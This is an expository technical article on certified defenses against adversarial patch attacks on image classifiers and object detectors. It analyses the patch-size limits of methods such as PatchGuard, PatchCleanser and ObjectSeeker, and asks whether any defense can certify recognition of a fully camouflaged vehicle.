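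Blocks have a higher limit than strips of the same width, because a patch touches a block only if the two overlap both horizontally and vertically. On a 224-pixel image, 25-pixel blocks can certify against patches up to 134 pixels wide, or 36 percent of the image, but each block shows only about 1 percent of the image. The more practical 75-pixel blocks have a limit of 84 pixels, slightly lower than that of 25-pixel strips. The classifier must also label 50,176 blocks instead of 224 strips.

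### Better votes from a better network

Since certificates depend on the lead, a network that recognises strips better should certify more pictures. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) keeps Levine and Feizi's counting rule but replaces the ResNet with a ViT. A ViT can skip completely blank blocks of the picture and relate all the visible ones to each other from the first layer. A ResNet must also process the blank areas, and it combines distant parts of a strip only gradually.

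With strips 19 pixels wide on 224-pixel ImageNet pictures, the largest ViT had 69.3 percent clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 43.8, 38.3 and 34.3 percent for patches covering 1, 2 and 3 percent of the image. A ResNet-50 with the same strips had 51.5 percent clean accuracy and 18.3 percent certified accuracy for 2 percent patches. Training and testing the ResNet on 37-pixel strips raised its certified accuracy to 27 percent, so strip width accounted for some of the gap, but a ViT of similar size was still about 6 points better.

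The ViT was also much faster, labelling 1,024 pictures in 31.5 seconds, compared with 149.5 for the ResNet-50. When Salman and colleagues used only every tenth strip, the time fell to 3.2 seconds, while certified accuracy at the 2 percent patch size fell only from 38.3 to 36.9 percent. Skipping strips reduces the total number of votes and the number a patch can touch by about the same factor, so the limit on patch size stays roughly the same.

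Wider strips lower the limit, although results at the customary patch sizes don't show this. Salman and colleagues tested the largest ViT with 37-pixel strips and got 73.2 percent clean accuracy, nearly 4 points more than with 19-pixel strips, while certified accuracy at the 2 percent size was almost unchanged at 38.2 percent. But they require the lead to be strictly greater than 2(m + s − 1), where m is the patch width and s the strip width. Widening the strips from 19 to 37 pixels therefore shrinks the largest patch they could certify from 93 to 75 pixels wide, or from 17 to 11 percent of the image's area.

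The strip limit depends only on the widths of the picture, the strips and the patch. A stronger network from 2025 or 2026 would get more of the 224 votes right but wouldn't add any votes, so raising the limit would take a different way of counting them. The recent defenses CertMask, HiCert and MRCert use masks instead of strip votes, so they don't change the limit either.

### Counting features inside one network

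Labelling hundreds of strips is slow. Several defenses get a similar set of votes from a single pass through a network whose features have small receptive fields. A feature's receptive field is the part of the picture it depends on. In a ResNet-50 the receptive field is 483×483 pixels, larger than a 224×224 picture, so even a small patch lies within the receptive field of most features. BagNet-17, a modified ResNet-50, has receptive fields of 17×17 pixels. On a 224×224 picture it produces 676 features in a 26×26 grid, with neighbouring receptive fields 8 pixels apart.

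A patch p pixels wide can affect at most (p + 17 − 1)/8 features along each axis, rounded up. A 32-pixel patch therefore affects at most a 6×6 window, or about 5 percent of the grid. An ordinary network averages the features, so a few extremely large values can still dominate the result. The defenses differ mainly in how they prevent this.

Clipped BagNet, which Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, squeezes every feature's score for each class into the range from −1 to 1. A patch that affects k features can change the difference between two classes' scores by at most 2k from what the clean features alone give. The clean features can outweigh that change only if there are more than k of them, so no certificate is possible when a patch affects half the grid or more. On a 26×26 grid, the largest patch that affects less than half the features is 128 pixels wide and covers 33 percent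 of the image. In practice, Clipped BagNet's certified accuracy nearly disappears with much smaller patches. In the PatchGuard tests on ImageNet, it was 13.4 percent for a 1 percent patch and 3.1 percent for a 3 percent patch.

BagCert, from *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021), turns each feature's score for a class into a 0 or 1 and adds up the votes. For every patch position, it then checks whether the right label's lead among the untouched votes is greater than the number of votes touched. This is more precise than Levine and Feizi's rule, which assumes that every vote the patch touches was originally for the right label.

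An example from the PatchGuard paper shows the difference. Eleven votes are in a row, all correct except the third, sixth and ninth, and a patch can affect any three neighbouring votes. The right label leads by 8 to 3, but Levine and Feizi's rule requires a lead of 6, so it doesn't certify the picture. The more precise rule does, because any three neighbours include one vote that was already wrong, so the attacker can only reduce the result to 6 to 5.

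Metzen and Yatsura report that this typically adds about 3 points of certified accuracy for the same model. On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 60 percent certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch and 86 percent clean accuracy, and it certified 10,000 pictures in 43 seconds. But the halfway limit remains, because if the patch touches half the votes, even a unanimous untouched half can't lead by more than its own number of votes.

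Both counting rules treat a vote as lost if the patch touches even one pixel of the area the vote is based on. For a strip 25 pixels wide and 224 high, one attacked pixel out of 5,600 is enough. Metzen and Yatsura acknowledge that their bounds are crude and suggest calculating how far an attacked region can move each score. Such a proof could certify patches beyond the halfway limit, because some of the touched votes might be safe, but it would require more computation than their simple count.

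### PatchGuard and larger patches

PatchGuard gets past the halfway limit by discarding suspicious features. For each class, it finds the window of features with the most evidence for that class, deletes the window and adds up the remaining evidence. The window is as large as the area the assumed patch could affect.

Suppose the picture shows a truck and the attacker wants the label "tree". If the patch produces more evidence for "tree" than any other window, PatchGuard deletes it. If the attacker keeps the evidence lower to avoid this, PatchGuard deletes a clean window containing at least as much. Either way, the total for "tree" can't exceed what the clean features outside the patch provide. The attacker can also erase all the evidence for "truck" inside the patch, and PatchGuard then deletes the strongest "truck" window that remains. PatchGuard certifies the picture if, for every patch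 position, the evidence for "truck" outside both the patch and the deleted window is at least as great as the evidence for any other class outside the patch.

On ImageNet, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 reached 26.0 percent certified accuracy against 2 percent patches, compared with 14.0 percent for derandomized smoothing and 7.1 percent for Clipped BagNet. PatchGuard's figure fell to 13.3 percent when the network was trained without masking its strongest window. Unlike strip voting, PatchGuard needs its window size set in advance. Salman and colleagues point out that a version built for 1 percent patches certifies nothing at 2 percent.

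The PatchGuard paper also tests much larger patches, using ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Against a 96×96 patch, which covers 18 percent of the image, clean accuracy was 91.1 percent and certified accuracy was 50.7 percent. This patch affects a 14×14 window, or 29 percent of the features. Removing two such windows leaves at least 42 percent of the features.

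With a 192×192-pixel patch, accuracy was 10 percent, the same as random guessing among ten classes. At that size, the window covers the entire 26×26 grid, leaving nothing to add up. By the window formula, this happens once the patch is 185 pixels wide and covers 68 percent of the image. PatchGuard therefore has a far higher patch-size limit than strip voting, though its accuracy drops well before the patch reaches that limit.

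The 50.7 percent figure depends heavily on the dataset. ImageNette's classes include a church, a parachute, a golf ball and a garbage truck, which are hard to confuse even when partly hidden. With a patch covering 3 percent of the image, PatchGuard certified 83.0 percent of ImageNette pictures but only 19.7 percent of ImageNet pictures. Distinguishing one armoured vehicle from another would be a problem more like ImageNet's.

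Xiang and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the task itself. They show five pictures in which a 96-pixel square hides the whole object and say that classification becomes almost impossible. Their certificate must also cover squares placed this way.

### A vehicle seen from the side

The published limits are for square patches, but a vehicle seen from the side is usually much longer than it is high. The number of vertical strips a region touches depends only on its width, and the number of horizontal strips only on its height. For example, a painted vehicle might fill a rectangle 150 pixels wide and 50 high, or 15 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image. With vertical strips 25 pixels wide, it touches 174 of the 224 strips, so a certificate is impossible. With horizontal strips 25 pixels high, it touches only 74, and a certificate requires a lead of 148 votes, or 66 percent of the total.

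If the vehicle turns to face the camera and appears 60 pixels wide, it touches only 84 vertical strips. The required lead falls to 75 percent, so a certificate becomes possible in principle. The number of horizontal strips it touches doesn't change. A defender who expects to see vehicles from the side might therefore prefer horizontal strips. However, Levine and Feizi tested horizontal strips only on MNIST, where certified accuracy was 45 percent, compared with 53 percent for vertical strips.

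PatchGuard's certified accuracy depends more on the patch's area than on its shape. Xiang and colleagues tested nine rectangles of roughly equal area, about 4 to 5 percent of the image, with sides from 16 to 144 pixels, and certified accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 78.0 and 80.7 percent. The 150×50-pixel vehicle would affect a window of 21×9 features, or 28 percent of the grid, almost the same share as a 96-pixel square. The defender would still need to know the shape in advance.

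These counts show how many votes the attacker can't affect, but not what those votes are based on. A 32-pixel sticker on the side of the 150-pixel vehicle touches 56 of the 174 vertical strips that show part of the vehicle. The other 118 still show clean bodywork, wheels or tracks, from which the network can recognise a truck. If the crew paints the whole vehicle, all 174 strips contain paint. The other 50 strips in the image show only what is on either side of the vehicle, such as grass, road or trees.

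Horizontal strips leave more votes untouched but have the same problem. The painted vehicle can be certified only if "truck" leads by at least 74 votes among the 150 untouched strips. The network would therefore have to classify about half of those strips as "truck", even though they contain no part of the vehicle.

A network should abstain on strips that show only background, as Levine and Feizi's voting rule allows. The only votes for "truck" on the clean picture would then come from strips that cross the vehicle. A vehicle v pixels wide crosses v + s − 1 vertical strips, so that is the largest lead it could have. But certification against a patch covering the whole vehicle requires twice that lead, 2(v + s − 1), at any distance. For example, a vehicle 20 pixels wide, far below the 88-pixel limit, crosses 44 strips but needs a lead of 88 votes, so at least 44 votes would have to come from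 strips that show only background.

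## Share of the image and share of the vehicle

The size limit in a patch certificate is a share of the image. But a defense can prove something useful only if its masks leave enough of the object visible to identify it, and the patch's share of the image is a poor measure of how much of the object stays visible.

The image share of an attacked region is its area as a percentage of the image the model receives. The vehicle share is the percentage of the vehicle's visible pixels that lie in the attacked region. At any distance, a sticker on a door has a small vehicle share, while full-surface camouflage has a vehicle share of about 100 percent. The image share of both changes with distance, lens and cropping. Certification papers, including the one on MRCert by Zhou and colleagues, use only image share or its equivalent in pixels.

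### One vehicle at three distances

In this example, a camera that records 1920×1080 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 10 degrees views a vehicle 7 m long and 2.4 m high from the side. At a distance of d metres, the frame is 2d × tan(5°) metres wide, or 175 m at 1,000 m. Each metre of the vehicle then spans 11 pixels, so the vehicle measures about 77×26 pixels. The table compares painting the whole vehicle with putting a 1 m square sticker on its side. It treats the vehicle as a solid rectangle, which slightly overstates its area.

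| Distance | Vehicle in the frame (pixels) | Image share of a full-surface pattern | Image share of the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 77×26 | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| 200 m | 384×132 | 2.4% | 0.15% |
| 100 m | 768×263 | 9.8% | 0.6% |

The pattern's vehicle share is 100 percent in every row, and the sticker's is 6 percent.

The painted vehicle covers less than 2 percent of the frame beyond about 220 m. But published certificates usually assume a square patch, and a square covering 2 percent of this frame is 204 pixels wide. The vehicle fits inside that square once it is about 380 m away. Beyond that distance, even a vehicle painted from end to end satisfies the standard 2 percent threat model, so a certificate for that frame would cover the paint.

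The image is hard to certify because at least one of PatchCleanser's masks hides the whole vehicle. With the usual 36 masks, and the mask-width formula applied separately to each side of the frame, each mask is 490 pixels wide and 350 high. At 1,000 m, that covers about 45 m of landscape in width and 32 m in height. Certification would therefore require the classifier to label the image "truck" from the surrounding countryside alone.

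On the full frame, the sticker is no easier to defend against than the paint. Even if the defender knew that the patch was only 11 pixels wide, with six mask positions across 1920 pixels each mask would have to be 329 pixels wide. A pair of masks that size could hide the whole vehicle almost wherever it stood. Cropping the picture solves this problem for the sticker but not for the paint.

### Cropping the distant vehicle

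If a system shrank the full frame to 224 pixels wide, the vehicle at 1,000 m would be about 9 pixels long and 3 high. A practical system would instead crop the area around the vehicle and enlarge it. If it scaled a 96×96-pixel crop up to 224×224, the vehicle would fill 80 percent of the width and measure about 180×61 pixels.

The vehicle's share of the image has gone from 0.1 to 22 percent, although the vehicle and its paint have not changed. A square patch that contains the vehicle would take up 65 percent of the input.

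PatchCleanser can use rectangular masks, which suit this shape better. For a 180×61 region, the formula gives masks of 187×88 pixels. One of them hides 33 percent of the input, and two hide at most 66 percent. Two masks hide about as much for a 112-pixel square patch, against which PatchCleanser certified 20.5 percent of ImageNet pictures. In every picture here, however, a single mask can hide the whole vehicle and leave only the ground and the sky, so the similar image share is not a good reason to expect a similar result.

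The sticker is now 26 pixels wide and covers 1.3 percent of the input, so a defender can use the 64-pixel-wide masks designed for the usual 2 percent patch. If the vehicle is in the middle of the crop, one mask hides at most 29 percent of the vehicle and two hide at most about 57 percent. That leaves the classifier at least 43 percent of the vehicle to work with, so a certificate is a realistic goal.

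The sticker covers about 13 times as large a share of the crop as the fully painted vehicle covers of the original frame, yet the sticker is far easier to certify against. A distant camouflaged vehicle can fall within a 2 percent limit on image share and still get no useful certificate.

### The same patch beside an object and on top of it

Experiments with object detectors show that image share explains little by itself. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) kept the patch at 1 percent of the image and varied where the attacker could put it.

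Their defense draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides and repeats. It then combines the boxes that the detector finds in the resulting 120 partly hidden pictures. An object has a certificate if, for every allowed patch position, at least one of these pictures excludes the patch and still shows enough of the object for the detector to find it.

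Certified recall is the fraction of labelled objects that the defended detector provably still finds, at least in part, under every allowed patch. On KITTI, a collection of road scenes photographed from a car, certified recall was 82.3 percent when the patch had to stay more than a tenth of the picture away from the object. It was 48.9 percent when the patch could be close to the object without touching it, and 10.3 percent when the patch could lie on top of the object.

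On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1 to 10 percent of the image. Certified recall barely changed for patches that stayed off the object, but it fell steadily for patches that could cover it.

The drop from 82.3 to 48.9 percent on KITTI occurs even though a patch beside an object covers none of it, probably because a mask can't always hide a nearby patch without also hiding part of the object. The share of the vehicle that the patch covers is therefore only a minimum for what the classifier or detector loses, and the masks usually hide more.

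ObjectSeeker doesn't need to know the patch size when it runs, and its threat model allows any size as long as the patch leaves part of the object uncovered. This condition in effect limits the share of the vehicle that a patch can cover, so it excludes full-surface camouflage even when the vehicle takes up only 0.1 percent of the frame.

### How often a small patch is as large as the object

*DetectorGuard* (2021), by Xiang and Mittal, presents an earlier certified defense for detectors. Its test patch was 32×32 pixels, or 0.6 percent of the image, well below the customary sizes for ImageNet. The paper reports that the patch still had a larger area than 15.2 percent of the objects in PASCAL VOC, 44.5 percent of those in COCO (a larger and harder collection of everyday scenes), and 44.6 percent of those in KITTI.

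A 64×64 patch covers about 2.5 percent of the image, which is within the customary range. Its area was larger than that of over a third of the VOC objects, two thirds of the COCO objects and three quarters of the KITTI objects. A long, thin object might still extend past the edges of a square patch with a larger area. But in road scenes, at least, a patch of customary size is often big enough to hide most or all of an object.

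Xiang and Mittal found that certified recall was much higher for kinds of object that appear larger in the pictures. They argue that this is less of a problem than it seems, because missing a large nearby object is more serious than missing a small distant one. That argument is reasonable for a self-driving car but less reassuring for a military camera used to find vehicles while they are still far away.

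### Small objects and small details

Classifiers show the same pattern. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures by how much of the image the labelled objects fill, using hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Against a 2 percent patch, certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. They note that a 32-pixel square can completely hide some small objects.

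Small objects are also harder to classify in unattacked pictures, so some of the decline may have nothing to do with masks. Object size also leaves much of the variation between classes unexplained. PatchCleanser certified every test picture of some classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4 percent of the pictures of Appenzellers, a Swiss breed of mountain dog. ImageNet has several similar Swiss breeds, so a mask probably doesn't have to hide much of an Appenzeller before the classifier confuses it with one of them.

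Certification therefore depends on how much identifying detail the masks hide and where the rest of it is. Xiang and colleagues tested the same kind of network, a ViT without special training on masked pictures, on flowers and house numbers. With a 2 percent patch, it certified 96.3 percent of pictures of 102 kinds of flower. With a 2.4 percent patch, it certified only 18.4 percent of pictures of house numbers, although there are just ten digits. The network classified at least 96 percent of the clean pictures correctly in both cases. A flower often has petals of the same colour and shape all around it, but hiding one stroke of an 8 can turn it into a 3.

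Traffic signs are an even more extreme case. Saxena and colleagues used a patch covering 2.4 percent of the image. For their smaller network, this meant a 5×5 patch and 9×9 masks on a 32×32 image, so each mask hid only 8 percent of the image. A mask near the border caused the normally trained network to misclassify about 3 percent of signs. The four masks over the centre raised the error rate to between 50 and 59 percent.

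These few central positions were enough to rule out a certificate for nearly every sign. The smaller network certified 1.7 percent of the signs, compared with 4.8 percent for the ResNet-50. The smaller network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, which differ only in their digits.

A vehicle has more than one identifying part. If a mask hides a tank's turret, its tracks and hull may still be visible. Whether those parts are enough depends on the task. Almost any part of a vehicle is enough to tell it from an empty field, but telling two variants of the same vehicle apart may depend on a single hatch or gun barrel. A patch that covers a small share of the vehicle could therefore prevent certification for the second task but not for the first.

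### What a network can learn from masked pictures

Saxena and colleagues then retrained both networks on partly hidden signs. They covered every training picture with two masks from the defense's own set, and half the time they chose one of the two from the 16 central positions. They didn't change the defense, so the proof still held. The smaller network's certified accuracy rose to 53.5 percent, not far below the ResNet-50's 60.0. With the defense running, clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

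The training also helped against actual patches. With the normally trained networks, PatchCleanser had slightly lowered accuracy, because the networks misclassified so many masked signs. The ResNet-50 classified 76.6 percent of attacked signs correctly without the defense and 74.6 percent with it. After retraining, it classified 85.7 percent correctly with the defense. These patches targeted the undefended network, though, so an attacker who took the defense into account might do better. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once per method and tested on 2,000 signs.

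The overall figure doesn't show how many speed-limit signs gained a certificate, so it isn't clear how far the training solved the problem of hidden digits. The 651 speed-limit signs make up about a third of the test set, so a network could reach 60 percent without certifying any of them. Training did remove the smaller network's large errors under single central masks, so that network probably learned to use whatever parts of the digits remained visible.

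Tests of Greedy Cutout, which trains on especially damaging masks, give similar evidence from other kinds of picture. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared it with PatchCleanser's ordinary training on randomly masked pictures. With a ViT, Greedy Cutout raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1 to 62.3 percent against a patch covering 3 percent of the image. On pictures of house numbers, where a small detail matters more, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 76.8 percent against a patch covering 2.4 percent.

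They also tried a much slower version that searches all 666 combinations of masks for the worst one. With a ResNet, this gained less than 2 points over the quick search on each of the four collections where running it was feasible. Choosing the training masks even more carefully therefore seems unlikely to help much. In some of the remaining failures, the masks hide the whole object, which Saha and colleagues say makes certification impossible.

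If a mask hides the front half of a truck during training, the rear wheels and cargo bed are still visible, and these go with the label "truck" wherever the vehicle is parked. A normally trained network may rely on the cab and make little use of the rest. Masked training corrects this, because the network can only reduce its errors by using the parts that remain.

If the mask hides the whole truck, only the surroundings are left as evidence for the label. A tank in the same place under the same mask would give the network exactly the same pixels with a different label, so no amount of training could make it classify both images correctly.

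In a real collection of photographs, different types of vehicle usually appear in different surroundings, and the network may learn that trucks tend to stand on roads and tanks in fields. Relying on this pattern could raise certified accuracy on test pictures from the same collection. But the network would then be classifying the surroundings instead of the vehicle, and it would label a truck in a field as a tank.

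## What can be certified when the patch covers the whole vehicle

If an attacker can rewrite every pixel of a vehicle, any certificate must depend only on the vehicle's surroundings. The proof is short and doesn't depend on masks or votes, so it also applies to new kinds of defense. But it relies on two assumptions that real vehicles and paint only partly satisfy.

### Two scenes that become one image

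A fixed camera takes two photographs. The first, t, shows a truck in a field. The second, e, is the same except that the truck is gone. The grid r has a zero at every pixel of the truck in t and a one at every other pixel.

1. The two photographs agree outside the truck's outline, so r ⊙ t = r ⊙ e.
2. The attacker may put any pixels inside the outline, including the grass that the empty photograph shows there.
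3. Starting from the truck photograph, the attacker can therefore produce the empty one exactly: r ⊙ t + (1 − r) ⊙ e = e.
4. The defense D receives only the image, so it gives the answer D(e) whether the field is really empty or an attacker has erased a truck.

A certificate for t requires D to output "truck" for every image the attacker can make from t. One of those images is e, an unaltered photograph of an empty field, so D would have to output "truck" for e as well. The attacker can also turn e into t by filling the outline with a picture of the truck, so a certificate for e would require D to mislabel t. A defense that labels both clean photographs correctly therefore can't certify either.

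Suppose a test set consists entirely of such pairs. For each pair, the defense either classifies both clean photographs correctly and certifies neither, or classifies at most one correctly and certifies at most that one. Clean accuracy and certified accuracy then add up to at most 100 percent, so a defense with 96 percent clean accuracy could certify at most 4 percent of the photographs.

The loss of clean accuracy grows with the number of classes. If ten types of vehicle take turns standing in the same spot, and the region is large enough to cover any of them, a certificate for one vehicle forces the same answer for the other nine. Certified accuracy therefore can't exceed 10 percent, and each point of it lowers clean accuracy by nine points.

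The argument holds however D works, so D could be PatchCleanser, a much larger network or a person looking at a screen. Randomizing its answers doesn't help, since D would still answer "truck" with the same probability for both scenes.

Defenses that only promise an alarm can certify both scenes, but only by raising the alarm on both clean photographs as well.

The same argument applies to a patch that covers only part of the vehicle, as long as it covers every pixel in which two scenes differ. If two variants of a tank differ only in the turret and the patch covers the turret, no defense can certify which variant the picture shows, though a defense might still certify that it shows a tank. Speed-limit signs are hard to certify for the same reason when a patch hides the digits.

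### When the surroundings differ

The first step is the easiest to challenge. A real truck casts a shadow and leaves tracks, and it's more likely to be on a road than in a pond. If any of this evidence lies outside the attacked region, the two photographs differ there. A defense can use that difference, so a certificate may still hold.

When the patch covers the whole vehicle, a certified prediction has to stay the same whatever the attacker puts in that region, so it can't depend on the vehicle. The certificate proves that the attacker can't change a prediction made from the background.

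Such guesses can be much more accurate than chance. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, one of them vehicles, and covered the box around each object with pieces of the background. Networks trained on these pictures chose the right class about 40 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs were right only 12 to 21 percent of the time.

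Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with an image-completion network. Six standard classifiers still identified the missing object 13.3 percent of the time on average, even though there were 1,000 possible classes. The best of 35 models had the correct class among its top five predictions about 40 percent of the time. About a quarter of the six classifiers' wrong first predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

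MSTAR is a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96×96 pixels of each 128×128 image, which left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time.

This experiment amounts to a certified defense. Suppose a defender blanks out the same central square in every image and then runs Shaya's network. No patch inside the square can change the answer, because the network never receives those pixels. The defense therefore has 73.3 percent certified accuracy against an attacker who can rewrite 56 percent of the image, including the whole vehicle, but it doesn't use any of the vehicle's pixels. PatchCleanser certified 20.5 percent of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering less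 than half as much of the image.

A vehicle's type can be identified from the background in MSTAR images because of how the dataset was collected. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), all the images of one vehicle type often have the same background. Vehicles in the field move around, so their background is a less reliable guide to their type.

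Shaya's other experiments suggest what happens when the background changes. ATRNet-STAR is a newer radar collection with 40 civilian vehicle types and several kinds of terrain. With the vehicle blanked out, a network scored 63.3 percent when the training and test images came from the same scenes. After training on sandstone and bare soil, it scored 6.9 percent on factory, urban and woodland scenes. A network that received only the position of the blank square scored 5.2 percent. A certificate based on the background would still be valid in the new scenes, but the defense would rarely identify the vehicle correctly, so there would be few pictures to certify.

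In those new scenes, the background also lowered accuracy when the vehicle was visible. Accuracy was 22.8 percent on full images and 30.8 percent when Shaya showed the network only the vehicle.

A sensible defender would therefore train a network to ignore the surroundings, but this would remove the only evidence a certificate could use. Xiao and colleagues tried this by pasting objects onto random backgrounds. The training raised accuracy on objects with mismatched backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on backgrounds alone to 15 percent, barely above chance.

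Another reason not to rely on the background is that a crew can choose where to park, whereas the patch model assumes that an attacker can't change anything outside the region. Xiao and colleagues found that, for 87.5 percent of the objects they tested, some background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

The extreme case is a defense that answers "tank" for every image. It has a valid certificate for every picture of a tank, even against a patch that covers the entire image. If 80 percent of the test pictures show tanks, its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy are both 80 percent. Reports of certified accuracy for whole-vehicle patches should therefore include the same network's score when the vehicle is hidden. Shaya recommends reporting that control for ordinary accuracy too. Testing different vehicles in the same places would also help.

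### Paint is weaker than the attacker in the proof

The second step allows the attacker to replace the truck with the exact grass behind it. Paint can't do that, because it would have to match the background pixel for pixel from the camera's position, in the light of that moment, and then change as soon as the truck or the camera moved. A painted truck still has edges, wheels and a dark gap under the hull, and a person can often still find it in a photograph.

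So the impossibility result applies to the patch model, and it doesn't rule out a detector that reliably finds painted trucks. It also doesn't rule out a proof if the threat model limits the colours or patterns an attacker can produce. With such a content limit, the attacker may no longer be able to turn the truck photograph into the empty one, in which case the argument fails at its third step.

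The difference between paint and the patch model probably shrinks with distance. At 1,000 m, the 7-metre vehicle in the earlier example is 77 pixels long and its wheels are a few pixels across. If a system shrinks the frame until the whole vehicle is 9 pixels long and 3 high, paint of roughly the right colour may be enough to hide it.

The argument can also fail if there is a second sensor whose readings the attacker doesn't control. A thermal camera, for example, might detect a warm engine under perfect paint. Video from the original camera helps less under the patch model, because the attacker can rewrite the vehicle's pixels in every frame. Real paint can't be changed between frames, so a painted truck's motion could well reveal it.

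Xiang and colleagues call the certification in ObjectSeeker, their defense for object detectors, "over-conservative" for physical attacks because it allows the attacker arbitrary pixel values and ignores the limits that printing and lighting impose. ObjectSeeker's failure to certify a vehicle is therefore not evidence that paint would hide it.

### How ObjectSeeker finds a partly covered object

ObjectSeeker is a good test of the argument because its masks, which each blank out everything on one side of a line, don't depend on the patch size.

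Suppose a picture is 1,000 pixels wide and a truck occupies columns 400 to 599. ObjectSeeker's 30 vertical lines are then 33 pixels apart. If a sticker covers columns 440 to 469, ObjectSeeker can remove it by blanking everything left of column 495. Just over half the truck remains visible, and the detector has a fair chance of finding it.

If the paint covers the whole truck, ObjectSeeker has to blank everything up to column 627 to remove the paint from the left, or everything from column 396 onwards to remove it from the right. Neither remaining piece contains any of the truck, and the horizontal lines have the same problem.

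Other mask shapes wouldn't help. A mask removes the patch only if it's zero wherever r is zero, and r is zero on every pixel of the vehicle, so any mask that removes the paint also removes the vehicle.

When part of the object is visible, what ObjectSeeker's guarantee means depends on the remaining steps. The detector runs on the original picture as well as the 120 partly blank ones, so it may find the same truck dozens of times, sometimes only its front or back. ObjectSeeker has to delete the duplicates without letting the attacker exploit the deletion.

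It drops a box found in a partly blank picture if a box with the same label from the original picture covers more than 60 percent of it. Then it groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one. On a clean picture, the original box for the truck usually eliminates all the duplicates. If a patch has made the detector miss the truck in the original picture, the truck's boxes from the partly blank pictures remain, and the merged box becomes part of the output.

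An attacker could try to plant a misleading "truck" box in the original picture that covers just enough of a good box to delete it. Let b be the good box, found in a picture where the mask has removed the patch, and let g be the truck's true box. The planted box has to cover more than 60 percent of b. At most |b \ g| pixels of that overlap lie outside the truck's true box, where |b \ g| is the area of b that lies outside g. The planted box must therefore overlap the true box by more than

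0.6 × |b| − |b \ g|

pixels. For example, if b covers 7,000 pixels and 700 of them are outside g, the overlap is more than 3,500 pixels. For a truck whose true box covers 14,000 pixels, that's a quarter of the box. Even a successful deletion leaves a "truck" box on part of the truck. If the attacker doesn't delete b, it survives or becomes part of a larger merged box.

To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues check every allowed patch position and look for a box for which this quantity, divided by the area of g, exceeds a chosen threshold. They usually set the threshold to zero, so they guarantee only that a correctly labelled box will overlap the object's true box.

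For a fully painted truck, b would have to come from a picture that shows none of the truck, and more than 40 percent of b would have to lie inside the truck's true box, which is now blank. A detector might conceivably draw such a box because of a shadow or a road next to the blank area, but it would then draw the same box beside an empty stretch of road that looked the same.

A detector could do the equivalent of always answering "tank" by outputting a box around the entire image for every label, so that every object has a correctly labelled box covering it. Xiang and colleagues point this out and guard against it by measuring clean performance in the conventional way, which counts oversized boxes as errors. They also offer a variant that certifies how closely a box fits the object, but only for patches far from the object.

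### Certified recall when the patch is on the object

DetectorGuard, the certified detector that came before ObjectSeeker, pairs an ordinary detector with a second network that estimates whether each part of the picture contains an object. The second network uses features that each depend on only 33×33 pixels. If it finds a cluster of object-like features that none of the detector's boxes accounts for, the system raises an alert. The system always either finds part of a certified object or raises an alert.

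A patch over the entire vehicle defeats both networks. The attacker can make the ordinary detector miss the vehicle and can also remove the evidence for it in the second network's features. Neither network then detects the vehicle, and because their outputs match, the system raises no alert.

Xiang and colleagues compared ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard using the same ordinary detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1 percent of the image. The table gives certified recall in percent. For a fair comparison, it uses the version of ObjectSeeker that doesn't guarantee the label, since DetectorGuard can't guarantee it either.

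| Defense | Pictures | Patch far from the object | Patch close to the object | Patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | PASCAL VOC | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | PASCAL VOC | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| DetectorGuard | COCO | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | COCO | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |

The detector was set to find 80 percent of the objects in clean PASCAL VOC pictures and 60 percent of those in clean COCO pictures. The last column is also the certified recall for a patch that could be anywhere, because patches over the object are the hardest case. If ObjectSeeker must also guarantee the label, the figures in that column fall to 18.0 and 15.5 percent.

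These figures are for a patch at the small end of the usual range, and a larger patch over the object lowers them. Xiang and colleagues tested patches over the object covering from 1 to 100 percent of the image, with different numbers of lines. The number of lines made little difference at any patch size, so finer masks do little for objects that a large patch covers. At 100 percent, no clean pixels are left, so certified recall has to be zero.

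The patch's shape mattered much less than its position. With the label guaranteed, certified recall on PASCAL VOC stayed between 16.8 and 21.3 percent for 1 percent rectangles, from long and flat to tall and narrow. Splitting the patch was more damaging. On 200 pictures, ObjectSeeker certified only 5.1 percent of objects against two patches of 0.5 percent each, even though Xiang and colleagues checked just a sample of the possible positions.

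Certified recall is low partly because some objects are small enough for the patch to hide, and no improvement to the detector would change that. In COCO, 47.2 percent of objects are smaller than the 1 percent patch, compared with 9.7 percent in PASCAL VOC.

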